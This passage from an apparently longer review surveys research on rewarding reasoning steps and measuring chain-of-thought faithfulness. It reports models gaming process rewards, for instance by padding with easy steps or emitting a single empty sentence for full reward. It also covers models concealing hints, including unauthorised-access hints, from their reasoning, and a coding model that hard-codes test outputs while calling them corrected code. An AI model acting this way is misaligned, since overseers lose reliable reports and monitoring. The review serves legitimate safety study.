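where $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour the model's weak points. A minimum weight keeps any claim from dropping out. Each type of claim starts with a weight of one seventh, or about 0.14. The model soon learned to recognise checks, and their weight fell to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 training steps. The weight on continuations rose to 0.24, but the model still scored below 0.05 on them in training. Extra weight cannot supply chess knowledge that the model lacks. The adaptive weights helped more when the model had first seen a million worked examples instead of 10,000. In that case, they cut the average error in win rates from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage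 points compared with fixed weights.

The main experiment compared three versions of each model: one that had learned only the format, one then rewarded for answers alone, and one rewarded for both answers and claims.

| Task and model | Measure | Format only | Answers rewarded | Answers and claims rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Accuracy | 0.215 | 0.541 | 0.545 |
| | Consistency | 0.978 | **0.312** | 0.985 |
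| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | 0.212 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| | Consistency | 0.961 | **0.721** | 0.978 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy | 0.446 | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| | Consistency | 0.821 | **0.621** | 0.889 |

Rewarding answers alone more than doubled accuracy in chess but made the reasoning less consistent. Rewarding both answers and claims restored consistency without reducing accuracy. The pattern also held for smaller chess models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

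On GSM8K, consistency means answer consistency, but in chess it means that the model recommends the move to which it gave the highest win rate. Kim and colleagues read the score of 0.312 as showing that nearly 70% of the Llama model's choices contradicted its own analysis. Some of those cases may be omissions instead, because the researchers gave the worst possible score to missing or degenerate reasoning and observed that models trained on answers alone often left out win rates.

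Results from the 4-billion-parameter model suggest that missing win rates explain much of the poor scores after training on answers alone. After that training, the model's average win-rate error was 100 percentage points, exactly the penalty for stating no win rate, and its consistency was zero, so it had almost certainly stopped giving win rates. This omission still makes the reasoning harder to check, but it is a different fault from giving reasoning that contradicts the answer.

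The claim reward includes consistency, which partly explains why the method scores well on that measure. A further GSM8K experiment helps separate the effects. When Kim and colleagues rewarded correct arithmetic but not consistency, consistency was 0.817, close to the format-only model's 0.821 and well above the 0.621 of the model trained on answers alone. When they rewarded consistency but not arithmetic, the share of correct calculations was 0.863, compared with 0.658 for the model trained on answers alone.

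Rewarding both gave a share of 0.905. A calculation counts as correct if it gives the stated result, even if it was the wrong calculation for the problem. For example, 45 − 15 = 30 in trace 2 would count as correct, although it uses the wrong product and the wrong discount. Rewarding answers alone also had a milder effect than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main GSM8K model, the share of correct calculations rose slightly, from 0.638 to 0.658, and it fell only in a second model that had no earlier training in reasoning.

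In chess, the claims became more accurate but remained unreliable. The Llama model trained on claims identified captures correctly 52% of the time, compared with 12% after training on answers alone. Its average win-rate error fell from 73 percentage points to 29. Both figures count missing claims as the maximum error. A reader could trust that the chosen move had the highest stated win rate, but could not rely on that rate being accurate.

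Kim and colleagues also tried using a language model to produce the process reward. GPT-4o-mini rated each piece of reasoning for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and these ratings were combined with the accuracy reward. Two other language models then scored the resulting reasoning from 1 to 5. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.2 after training with the judge and 3.4 after training with claim checking, while Gemini 3 Flash gave 2.6 and 3.5. Training with the judge took about 25% longer, and the model drifted towards an informal style of thinking out loud, which GPT-4o-mini may have scored as careful reasoning. The experiment does not settle whether language models can supervise steps, because GPT-4o-mini rated the general quality of the whole text instead of verifying each claim against the engine's analysis.

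### Filtering out solutions whose scores disagree

Most reasoning has no fixed format and no engine to check it, so developers have to rely on a learned model to score the steps. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this scorer to choose which solutions the model trains on, but base the reward only on the answer.

The model writes, say, 16 solutions to a problem, and the method keeps eight, aiming for equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Among the right answers, it discards those that have only one step or are too long, and keeps those with the highest average step scores. Among the wrong answers, one version of the method keeps the solutions with the worst steps, and another picks at random. In the ticket example, with a good scorer, the method would remove trace 2 before training and keep trace 4.

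Ye and colleagues compared this filter with rewarding answers alone and with adding the step scores to the reward. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with the better version of the filter for each model.

| Model | Answers alone | Step scores in the reward | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
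| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

The gains from filtering are modest and depend on the version used. The version that did best with the 7B model brought the LLaMA model down to 22.7%, below the result for answers alone. Filtering also requires extra samples and scoring, although it kept its advantage when Ye and colleagues gave both methods equal computation.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, audited the reasoning steps and found flaws in 26% of the correct answers that the 7B model gave before this training. The filter discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct answers, which removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the scorer was better than chance but far from reliable. By these figures, about 18% of the answers that remained had flawed reasoning.

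After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the filtered model and 8% of those from the model trained on answers alone, a small difference. Both figures are far below the 26% found before training, although the audits may have covered different problems. If the fall is real, training on answers alone improved the reasoning here, whereas it made the reasoning worse in chess. This may be because a maths solution needs most of its steps to reach the answer, so rewarding the answer also favours correct steps. A chess model can find a good move without writing down an accurate win rate, and answer-only training does not reward it for writing one.

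### Learning to please the step scorer

Adding step scores to the reward made all three of Ye and colleagues' models less accurate on average than rewarding answers alone. The solutions grew longer and more repetitive, because the reward used the average step score, which a model can raise by adding easy steps. For example, a solution with three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an average of 0.70. Adding seven harmless restatements that each score 0.98 raises the average to about 0.90 without fixing the bad step.

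In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They rewarded it only with scores from a process reward model, not for correct answers. With a process reward model from the company Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

As a test of what the scorer was rewarding, another model rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the mathematics improved, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

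Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with a scorer from Alibaba's Qwen team, using the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," and stop. This earned full reward because the sentence makes no mathematical claim that could be wrong. The reward measured whether each step was correct but not whether it helped solve the problem. OpenAI's labelling scheme for *Let's Verify Step by Step* had distinguished the two by marking correct but unhelpful steps as neutral.

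This was a stress test, with a small model, very hard problems and no reward for right answers. But Ye and colleagues got better results using the same Qwen scorer as a filter than from checking answers alone, and a small Skywork scorer also worked as a filter. How developers use a scorer can therefore matter more than which scorer they choose. A filter can only select from solutions the model has already written, and the answer check still determines which ones count as good. But filtering puts some pressure on the model to suit the scorer, since the model trains on the solutions that score well.

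Models also game process rewards outside maths. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique other models' responses, with a process reward for matching human critiques. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. After the measure was changed, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The remedy was to instruct the judge to check for repetition first.

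Fixed rules are harder to exploit through style, but they can also have loopholes. A chess model could raise its average score by analysing the same easy move several times, so Kim and colleagues count only the first analysis of each move when they evaluate the reasoning.

### Weaker and contrary results

A small experiment on GSM8K shows that accuracy and sound reasoning do not always go together, even when the reward targets steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. It answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded only for its answers.

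The step-rewarded model's reasoning was less valid by the paper's own measurements, although the abstract says it was more valid. On 45 test questions, 22% of solutions had no contradictions or unsupported jumps under the step reward, compared with 40% under the answer reward and 60% under a mixture of nine parts step reward to one part answer reward. The step-rewarded solutions were the longest, and some repeated steps or digressed before returning to the problem. A solution can contradict itself even when each step matches a reference calculation.

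A model trained with one part step reward to nine parts answer reward reached 49.3% accuracy, lower than with the answer reward alone. Palandye and colleagues trained only once with each reward, so they cannot say how much of any difference is due to chance. The step-rewarded model had the lowest share of matching steps on the 45 questions, which is odd because its training rewarded matching steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for either side, and its accuracy figures shouldn't be treated as evidence about reasoning.

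*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found little benefit from process reward models. It trained models on problems that combine images and text, and tracked a score that reflects both correct answers and reasoning consistent with them. With rewards for answers alone, this score peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps and fell to 47% by step 140, even as the answers improved. Adding a process reward model made no substantial difference. Ranking the solutions within each group worked better, improving both accuracy and consistency. The decline under answer-only rewards agrees with the chess results, but rewarding correct steps did not remedy it as it did in chess. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues checked claims against known facts, whereas a process reward model only estimates whether a step is right and may do this less well for images.

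### Tasks without checkable steps

Process supervision has produced the clearest improvements on tasks where people can tell whether a step is correct. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that it did not know how far its results would extend beyond maths. Uesato and colleagues expected the gap between rewarding steps and rewarding only answers to be wider in other domains. In maths, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, but an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might succeed by manipulating users. Answer-only training would then reinforce the manipulation. Process supervision is therefore more desirable for open-ended tasks, but it is also harder to carry out on them.

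*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained models to judge which of two responses people would prefer, using either the human choices alone or additional supervision of the reasons the models gave. Both kinds of model earned almost the same reward for picking the right response. But with choices alone, the reasons became more generic and superficial, and their measured quality ended about 24% below that of the model with supervised reasons. Good outcomes and good reasoning were therefore also separable in a task that calls for judgement. However, a language model scored the reasons, so the improvement reflects that model's assessment and could not be confirmed with an engine or calculator.

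*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether a solution had succeeded, then tested whether they could also find its first error. The training helped with both maths and agent tasks, which involve taking a series of actions, but the gains were smaller and less even for agent tasks. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively. For example, if an agent books a hotel without checking the dates, every action it took may be valid, so a scorer that labels each step as correct or incorrect cannot record the missing check.

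### Whether the steps produce the answer

A reward for correct steps is based on the text of the reasoning, so it does not by itself show that the model used those steps to reach its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on answers alone use their written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. If that probability is already high after a few words, the rest of the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

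Training on answers made the reasoning less important to the answer in 19 of 40 reasoning tasks. In 18 tasks, the importance score ended below 0.1, close to its minimum of zero. Yu and colleagues found that for tasks where the reasoning mattered little and was too vague for another model to use, training a model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. A step reward could make the reasoning in such tasks correct without making it matter more to the answer.

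Only one of the experiments that reward steps, by Kim and colleagues, includes a test of this kind. They altered the win rates in the model's written reasoning so that a different move had the highest one, and counted how often the final move changed. It changed in 94% of positions for the model trained on claims and in 42% for the model trained on answers alone. When they instead replaced the move named in the conclusion, the figures were 84% and 58%. In the ticket example, the equivalent test would change 40 to 50 in the written working. A model that uses its working would then answer £40, but one that copies from the answer key would still answer £30.

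The result is good evidence that the final move depends on the text just before it. The gap between the models may overstate how much they differ, because the model trained on answers alone often gave nearly identical win rates or none, which left little to reorder. The model trained with the claim reward was also rewarded for picking the move with the highest stated win rate, so following altered win rates is close to what it was trained to do.

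The model may have compared the moves and then chosen the best one, or it may have favoured a move from the start and written the highest win rate beside it. The test cannot distinguish these cases, because in both the text would be consistent and the final move would change when someone altered the numbers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change something before the model starts to write, such as adding a hint to the question, and then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

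## Experiments that test or train for faithful reasoning

Because traces 1 and 4 in the ticket example contain the same words, researchers test faithfulness by changing the reasoning or the question and seeing how this affects the answer. Most of the evidence comes from three tests.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning off and make the model answer at once | How much of the reasoning the answer needed | Why the model could answer early, since a copied answer and easy mental arithmetic look alike |
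| Put an error into the reasoning and let the model continue | Whether the answer follows the text | Whether something outside the text also influenced the answer |
| Plant a hint in the question | Whether the reasoning mentions an influence that changed the answer | Whether the reasoning is faithful when there is no hint, or when the hint leaves the answer unchanged |

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

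Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the first two tests in the form that later work uses. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

The early answering test cuts each chain of thought after every sentence and asks the model for its answer at each point. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the answer was probably settled before the model wrote the reasoning. In another test, a different model rewrites one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continues from there. One question asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not among the options, and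 chose 4.67%.

The scores below run from 0 upwards, and a higher score means that the answer depended more on the reasoning.

| Questions | Early answering | Planted errors | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA, logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag, text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
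| ARC Easy, school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions but to fewer than 10% of the school science questions. On LogiQA, the model's answers depended heavily on the reasoning, even though the reasoning barely improved accuracy.

Two further tests ruled out other ways the text might help. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone was not enough. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model was not storing information in its choice of phrases. Larger models depended less on their reasoning for most tasks, probably because they could more often answer without it.

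Early answering tests whether a model needs its reasoning, while planted errors test whether wrong reasoning constrains what it does next. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates these two questions. A model might be able to do a sum without writing it out and still follow a written mistake. Lanham and colleagues warn that passing either test does not guarantee faithfulness. The text can drive the answer and still leave out part of the explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that such tests also usually score a whole response and don't show what each step contributed.

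### Planting a hint

In April 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known hint experiment on reasoning models, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one. Some hints were neutral, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or an answer placed in made-up metadata. For a more worrying kind, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it the answer, and let it decide whether to use that answer. They confirmed that the models had used the hints, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned them.

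Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%, so both models usually left out the hints that an overseer would most want to know about. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

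Both models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions, while Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning mattered more on harder addition problems. These results need not conflict, because the two experiments measure different properties. A model can depend heavily on its reasoning and still leave out what drew it to a particular option. Anthropic suggests that a model might be unable to avoid revealing its real reasons on tasks hard enough to require a chain of thought. Anthropic's multiple-choice questions did not require one, since a hint supplies the whole answer.

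The researchers then tried to raise the rate at which a model mentions hints by continuing outcome-based training on an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They expected that a model rewarded for right answers to difficult maths and coding problems would use its reasoning more, and so would mention hints more. The rate at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, and much more training did not raise it further.

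A last experiment rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of questions, yet in most of the test settings it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In one example, a medical question asked which of four things raises the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish. The model argued at length for fish and never mentioned the hint. A step scorer with medical knowledge could have caught that answer because the invented argument was false, but it would have found no error if the hint had been right.

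### Disputes over what an unmentioned hint means

How often models acknowledge using a hint depends on the type of hint and how the responses are scored. With Claude Sonnet as judge, *Lie to Me* found that a set of newer open models acknowledged 79% of hints involving unethical access to information and 54% of hints based on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people. Under a second scoring procedure, the rate for sycophancy was 97%, the highest of all the hint types. Because the two procedures differ by 43 points on the same type of hint, it is unsafe to compare rates between papers.

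Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test because a written explanation has to compress a very large computation, so leaving out a hint may make it incomplete without making it false. They repeated the test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. When they took the reasoning that had failed and replaced it with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also made the model unlearn individual steps of that reasoning, which changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test with one of the Llama models.

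Their other argument uses repeated sampling. Suppose a model answers the same hinted question $n$ times, and $c$ of those answers mention the hint. The chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen answers mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For the professor hint, one model reached about 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the model can report the hint but often doesn't. But a model that mentions the hint in only 14% of its answers would also reach 0.91 with 16 attempts, and users and monitors normally see only one answer. For the hints in metadata or in visual markers, extra attempts hardly helped.

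They argue more convincingly that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it. The professor's opinion might skew how a model weighs the evidence, and that weighing might then produce the answer. The written steps would then contribute to the answer, but a monitor looking for undue influence would still miss the hint's influence on them.

Training on one measure of faithfulness may not improve the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares measures that alter the text with measures that alter information stored in the model's parameters, and finds the two related but asymmetric. Researchers who claim that a method makes reasoning more faithful therefore need to specify which measure they used.

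### Following information from the question to the answer

Hint tests detect only the influences that researchers thought of planting. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) look for a measure that works without a hint. In faithful reasoning, everything in the prompt $P$ that matters to the answer $A$ should pass through the chain of thought $C$, giving the path $P \to C \to A$. A shortcut runs directly from $P$ to $A$.

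Suppose a question has four equally likely answers and the prompt fixes which one the model gives. Picking one of four takes 2 bits of information. If the reasoning rules out two options and says nothing to separate the other two, it supplies 1 bit. The other bit reached the answer by another path:

$$\underbrace{I(P;A)}_{2 \text{ bits}} = \underbrace{I(C;A)}_{1 \text{ bit}} + \underbrace{I(P;A \mid C)}_{1 \text{ bit}}$$

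Here $I(P;A \mid C)$ is the information about the answer that a reader can still get from the prompt after seeing the reasoning. The information missing from the reasoning might have come from an answer key, or from a simple inference that the model never wrote down.

Jia and colleagues set three requirements for the reasoning. It should be sufficient, meaning a reader can predict the answer from it; complete, meaning $I(P;A \mid C)$ is close to zero; and necessary, meaning that changing it would change the answer. In the example, the reasoning is neither sufficient nor complete.

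They measure sufficiency by giving the reasoning to a separate model and calculating how uncertain that model remains about the answer. For the other two, they calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token would affect the model's probability of giving its answer. Let $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ be the total effects of the tokens in the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Then

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A} \qquad\qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

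The first measure is the prompt's share of the total effect, and a high value suggests a shortcut. The second is the reasoning's share. If the effects are 30 for the prompt, 60 for the reasoning and 10 for the answer's own tokens, the measures are 0.3 and 0.6. Neither measure shows which part of the prompt mattered, so a model that uses the ticket price and one that uses the answer key could score the same.

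As a check, the researchers compared two models on hinted questions where the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The three measures above ranked the models in the same order, but an alternative measure of necessity, which hides the reasoning and compares the answer probabilities, ranked them in the opposite order. Comparing only two models is weak validation, because a random ranking would be correct half the time.

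The training method rewards the model for the final result, on the same samples as ordinary training, and changes only how that reward alters the model. The most consistent version, CoT Gradient, lets only positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the parameter update. Two other versions block the direct connection from the prompt to the answer during the update, one in the whole calculation and one only in the learning signal. A fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt to make shortcuts from it less reliable.

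They tested the methods in three settings. In the first, arithmetic problems came with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. A small model under ordinary training learned to follow the guess even when it was wrong, and rarely mentioned it. With all four methods, the model mentioned the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also gave the best accuracy when the guess was wrong. When the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning, the ordinarily trained model's answers increasingly followed the prompt. With three of the four methods, the reasoning had about as much influence as the prompt, or more.

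In the second setting, a model had to repair faulty code and earned its reward by passing tests it could see. All versions learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the ordinarily trained model's reasoning. CoT Gradient and two of the other methods made it appear there far more often, but the version that blocked only the learning signal did not.

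This makes the cheating easier to catch, but "faithful" is too generous a word for some of the results. In the printed examples, the reasoning contains the table and describes it as a corrected version of the code. A monitor that understands code would notice the cheating, but the description would mislead a reader who trusted it.

In the third setting, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions or stop the model from following wrong hints, but it kept the rate of explicit acknowledgements steady, whereas the rate fell under ordinary training. A looser measure reached about 90%, but this is weaker evidence if the measure counts any reasoning that contains the hinted value, as the researchers' measure for arithmetic does. A model that follows the hint "42"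 and writes "so the answer is 42" would then count, even though it doesn't say where the number came from.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Another approach uses a test of faithfulness in training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) runs a model on a question twice, once with a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key, and once without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the run with the cue and predicts the answer from the run without it. If the prediction is right, the reasoning becomes a good example. If it is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it, and the simulator tries again, up to ten times. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the good examples and less likely to produce the failed ones.

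The method doesn't punish the model for relying on a cue, only for giving a misleading picture of whether it did. Nor can the model score well by blaming the cue every time. The evaluation combines the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share caught} \times \text{share cleared}}$$

A simulator that catches 90% of the influenced answers and wrongly flags 40% of the others scores $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6}$, or about 0.73. Training raised this score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Hase and Potts kept six kinds of cue out of training to test whether the gains would extend to them. They found one clear limit. Training on cues that argue for an answer did not improve results on cues that argue against one.

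The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points when the questions were changed in varied ways instead of having cues added, for instance by asking about the least of something rather than the most. The large gain was therefore in reporting a recognisable kind of outside influence, while the model's explanations of how it thinks about a subject improved much less. Having the model rewrite its failed reasoning was also five times more efficient than relying on reinforcement learning to produce good examples by chance.

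Other attempts to train for faithfulness have had less effect. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), standard fine-tuning raised a model's unfaithfulness score from 17.3 to between 18.8 and 19.8, depending on the learning rate. A version designed to account for faithfulness gave nearly the same scores. A joint version brought the score back to about 17 at the lowest learning rate, but did no better than standard fine-tuning at the highest.

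### Removing what the model writes after it has an answer

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, turn early answering into a training signal. Their method, ProFIL, targets text that a model writes after it could already have answered correctly. They stop the chain of thought $y$ after each step $t$ and force an answer $F$. The commitment point is the first step at which that answer matches the correct one, $a^*$:

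$$c = \min\{t : F(x, y_{1:t}) = a^*\}$$

where $x$ is the question. In a chain of ten steps with a commitment point at step 4, the last six steps count as padding. Self-correction before that point does not, so a model may still go wrong and recover.

Forcing an answer after every step is too slow for large-scale training, so the researchers do it only once, on samples from the original model. They use the results to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether a step is padding. They then freeze the probe and a copy of the original model. During training, the frozen copy processes each solution written by the model being trained, and the probe scores the copy's activations. If the average score reaches a threshold, the filter sets the reward and the advantage to zero, even if the answer is correct. Because the probe and the copy are frozen,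 the model can't change how a given text is scored, but it could still learn to write text that gets a low score.

The table compares ordinary training on answers with training that adds the filter. For three of the tasks, the padding rate is the share of solutions that the probe flags. For tool use, it is the average share of planning blocks that it flags.

| Task | Padding, ordinary | Padding, filtered | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, filtered |
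|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 0.6% | 0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux, general knowledge | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal summarise this as a reduction in padding of 11% to 100%. The 100% is a fall from three flagged solutions to none among 500. Only the programming result is both large and clearly outside the statistical uncertainty, and the change in accuracy there depends on how it is measured. In the paper's main comparison, the best score each model reached during training rose from 0.30 to 0.37. At the end of training, with each model always choosing its most likely next token, accuracy fell from 0.214 to 0.183, or from 28 problems solved to 24 out of 131. That difference is too small to establish a loss, but it does not support the claimed gain.

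GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, also provided evidence that padding fell, judging 49% of the ordinary programming solutions faithful and 73% of the filtered ones. But when a judge compared pairs of programming solutions, it found the ordinary one more padded in only 57% of pairs, close to an even split. A simple length penalty made the solutions shorter but raised the padding rate to 37.4%, so the filter does more than encourage brevity. Parekh and Goyal trained only once per condition, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

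Even a perfect filter of this kind would not make trace 4 faithful. The model could have answered £30 from the key straight away, so nearly all of its arithmetic would count as padding. Training would reward it for writing less arithmetic, but not for mentioning the key. A model that calculated the sum without writing it out would be trained in the same way. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge this limit, saying that they measure whether the model keeps writing after the answer is available, not whether the visible steps caused the answer.

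### Faithful to a passage, a standard or a reference solution

Several papers from 2026 use "faithful" in a sense that doesn't concern the link between the text and the model's computation. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) study questions that come with a passage of text, and call a sentence faithful if the passage supports it. When the final answer is right, a process reward model gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 or −1. When it finds an unsupported sentence, the system also has the model try again from the text just before that sentence, so that training can directly compare a bad continuation with another attempt.

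On one set of news questions, a small model gave supported answers 67% of the time, but 94% of its chains of thought contained at least one unsupported sentence. To test whether those sentences mattered, the researchers collected cases with a right answer and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported statements. The small model failed 59% of them. Across five sets of questions, the researchers' method raised the model's accuracy score from 45 to 62 and the share of supported answers from 66% to 80%. These are good results for grounding reasoning in a source, but they don't show whether the model used the sentences it wrote.

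*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GeoFaith, which draws its reward from inside the model. Its stated target is "observable" faithfulness, meaning reasoning that is logically valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. In this report's terms, that is mostly step correctness and answer consistency, although the internal reward makes GeoFaith sound closer to causal faithfulness.

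The reward for a solution $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{out}}(\tau) + \lambda\left(-\tilde{U}(\tau) - \tilde{P}(\tau)\right)$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. $\tilde{U}$ measures how uncertain a separate model is about the reasoning model's final internal state, which tends to be lower for good reasoning. $\tilde{P}$ tracks how uncertain the model is about its answer as the reasoning proceeds, and penalises uncertainty that stays flat, jumps suddenly or swings back and forth. Copying from an answer key could trigger the penalty for flatness, since the model would be sure from the start. So could an easy sum.

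Three language models judged the steps of the resulting reasoning. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Steps judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None beyond the original | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| | Answers alone | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| | Nie and colleagues' method | 47.5% | 51.2% |
| | GeoFaith | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | None beyond the original | 66.0% | 79.2% |
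| | Answers alone | 69.6% | 76.9% |
| | Nie and colleagues' method | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| | GeoFaith | 73.9% | 82.6% |

GeoFaith improves the averages in both columns, though the gains in faithfulness are modest. On hard science questions, however, 33.9% of the smaller model's steps were judged faithful after GeoFaith, compared with 37.7% after training on answers alone. The method of Nie and colleagues, which scored sentences against a passage, left both models with lower average step scores than they started with. The smaller model's score rose on one of the four sets, 2WikiMultihopQA, from 67.1% to 74.6%.

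The name is most misleading in Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, whose "Path Faithfulness Reward" measures agreement with a reference solution. The model first writes several solutions with the right answer in front of it, and the system keeps the one that makes that answer most likely. It then scores each step of a new attempt by how much the attempt so far raises the probability of some remaining part $s_t$ of the reference:

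$$r(z_i) = \max_t \left[\log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\right]$$

$q$ is the question, $p_i$ is the attempt up to step $z_i$, and $p_{\text{masked}}$ is the same attempt with its content masked. If the rest of the reference has a probability of 0.2 after the real steps and 0.05 after the masked ones, the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The last step gets a separate score for how likely it makes the right answer. The reward, including this score, applies only when every attempt at a question has failed.

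Zhong and colleagues evaluated only the final answers. Average accuracy was 70.7% on a reading test, compared with 68.4% for the best competing method, and 24.3% on medical questions, compared with 22.9%. Trace 4 would earn the same score as trace 1 under this reward, because both match the reference word for word. The experiment therefore tested learning from partly correct attempts, but not whether a chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer.

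A similar ambiguity affects *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, where models receive a "faithfulness" reward only if the answer is correct and the reasoning is consistent with it. The reward helped keep reasoning and answers consistent, but the models came to rely on shortcuts during training and did not learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning.

### How much of this concerns process supervision

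Very little of this evidence comes from process supervision in the ordinary sense, where a reward depends on whether each step is correct. Anthropic still rewarded answers, and Jia and colleagues changed how the update works. Hase and Potts supervised the reasoning for whether it predicts behaviour, so a chain of thought full of bad arithmetic could pass. ProFIL scores steps for their timing and then filters whole solutions, and GeoFaith uses internal signals. Nie and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues did score the content of individual steps, but they did not test what caused the answer. Verifiable process supervision, the claim-checking method for chess, is the closest case, because Kim and colleagues altered the written win rates and saw the move change.

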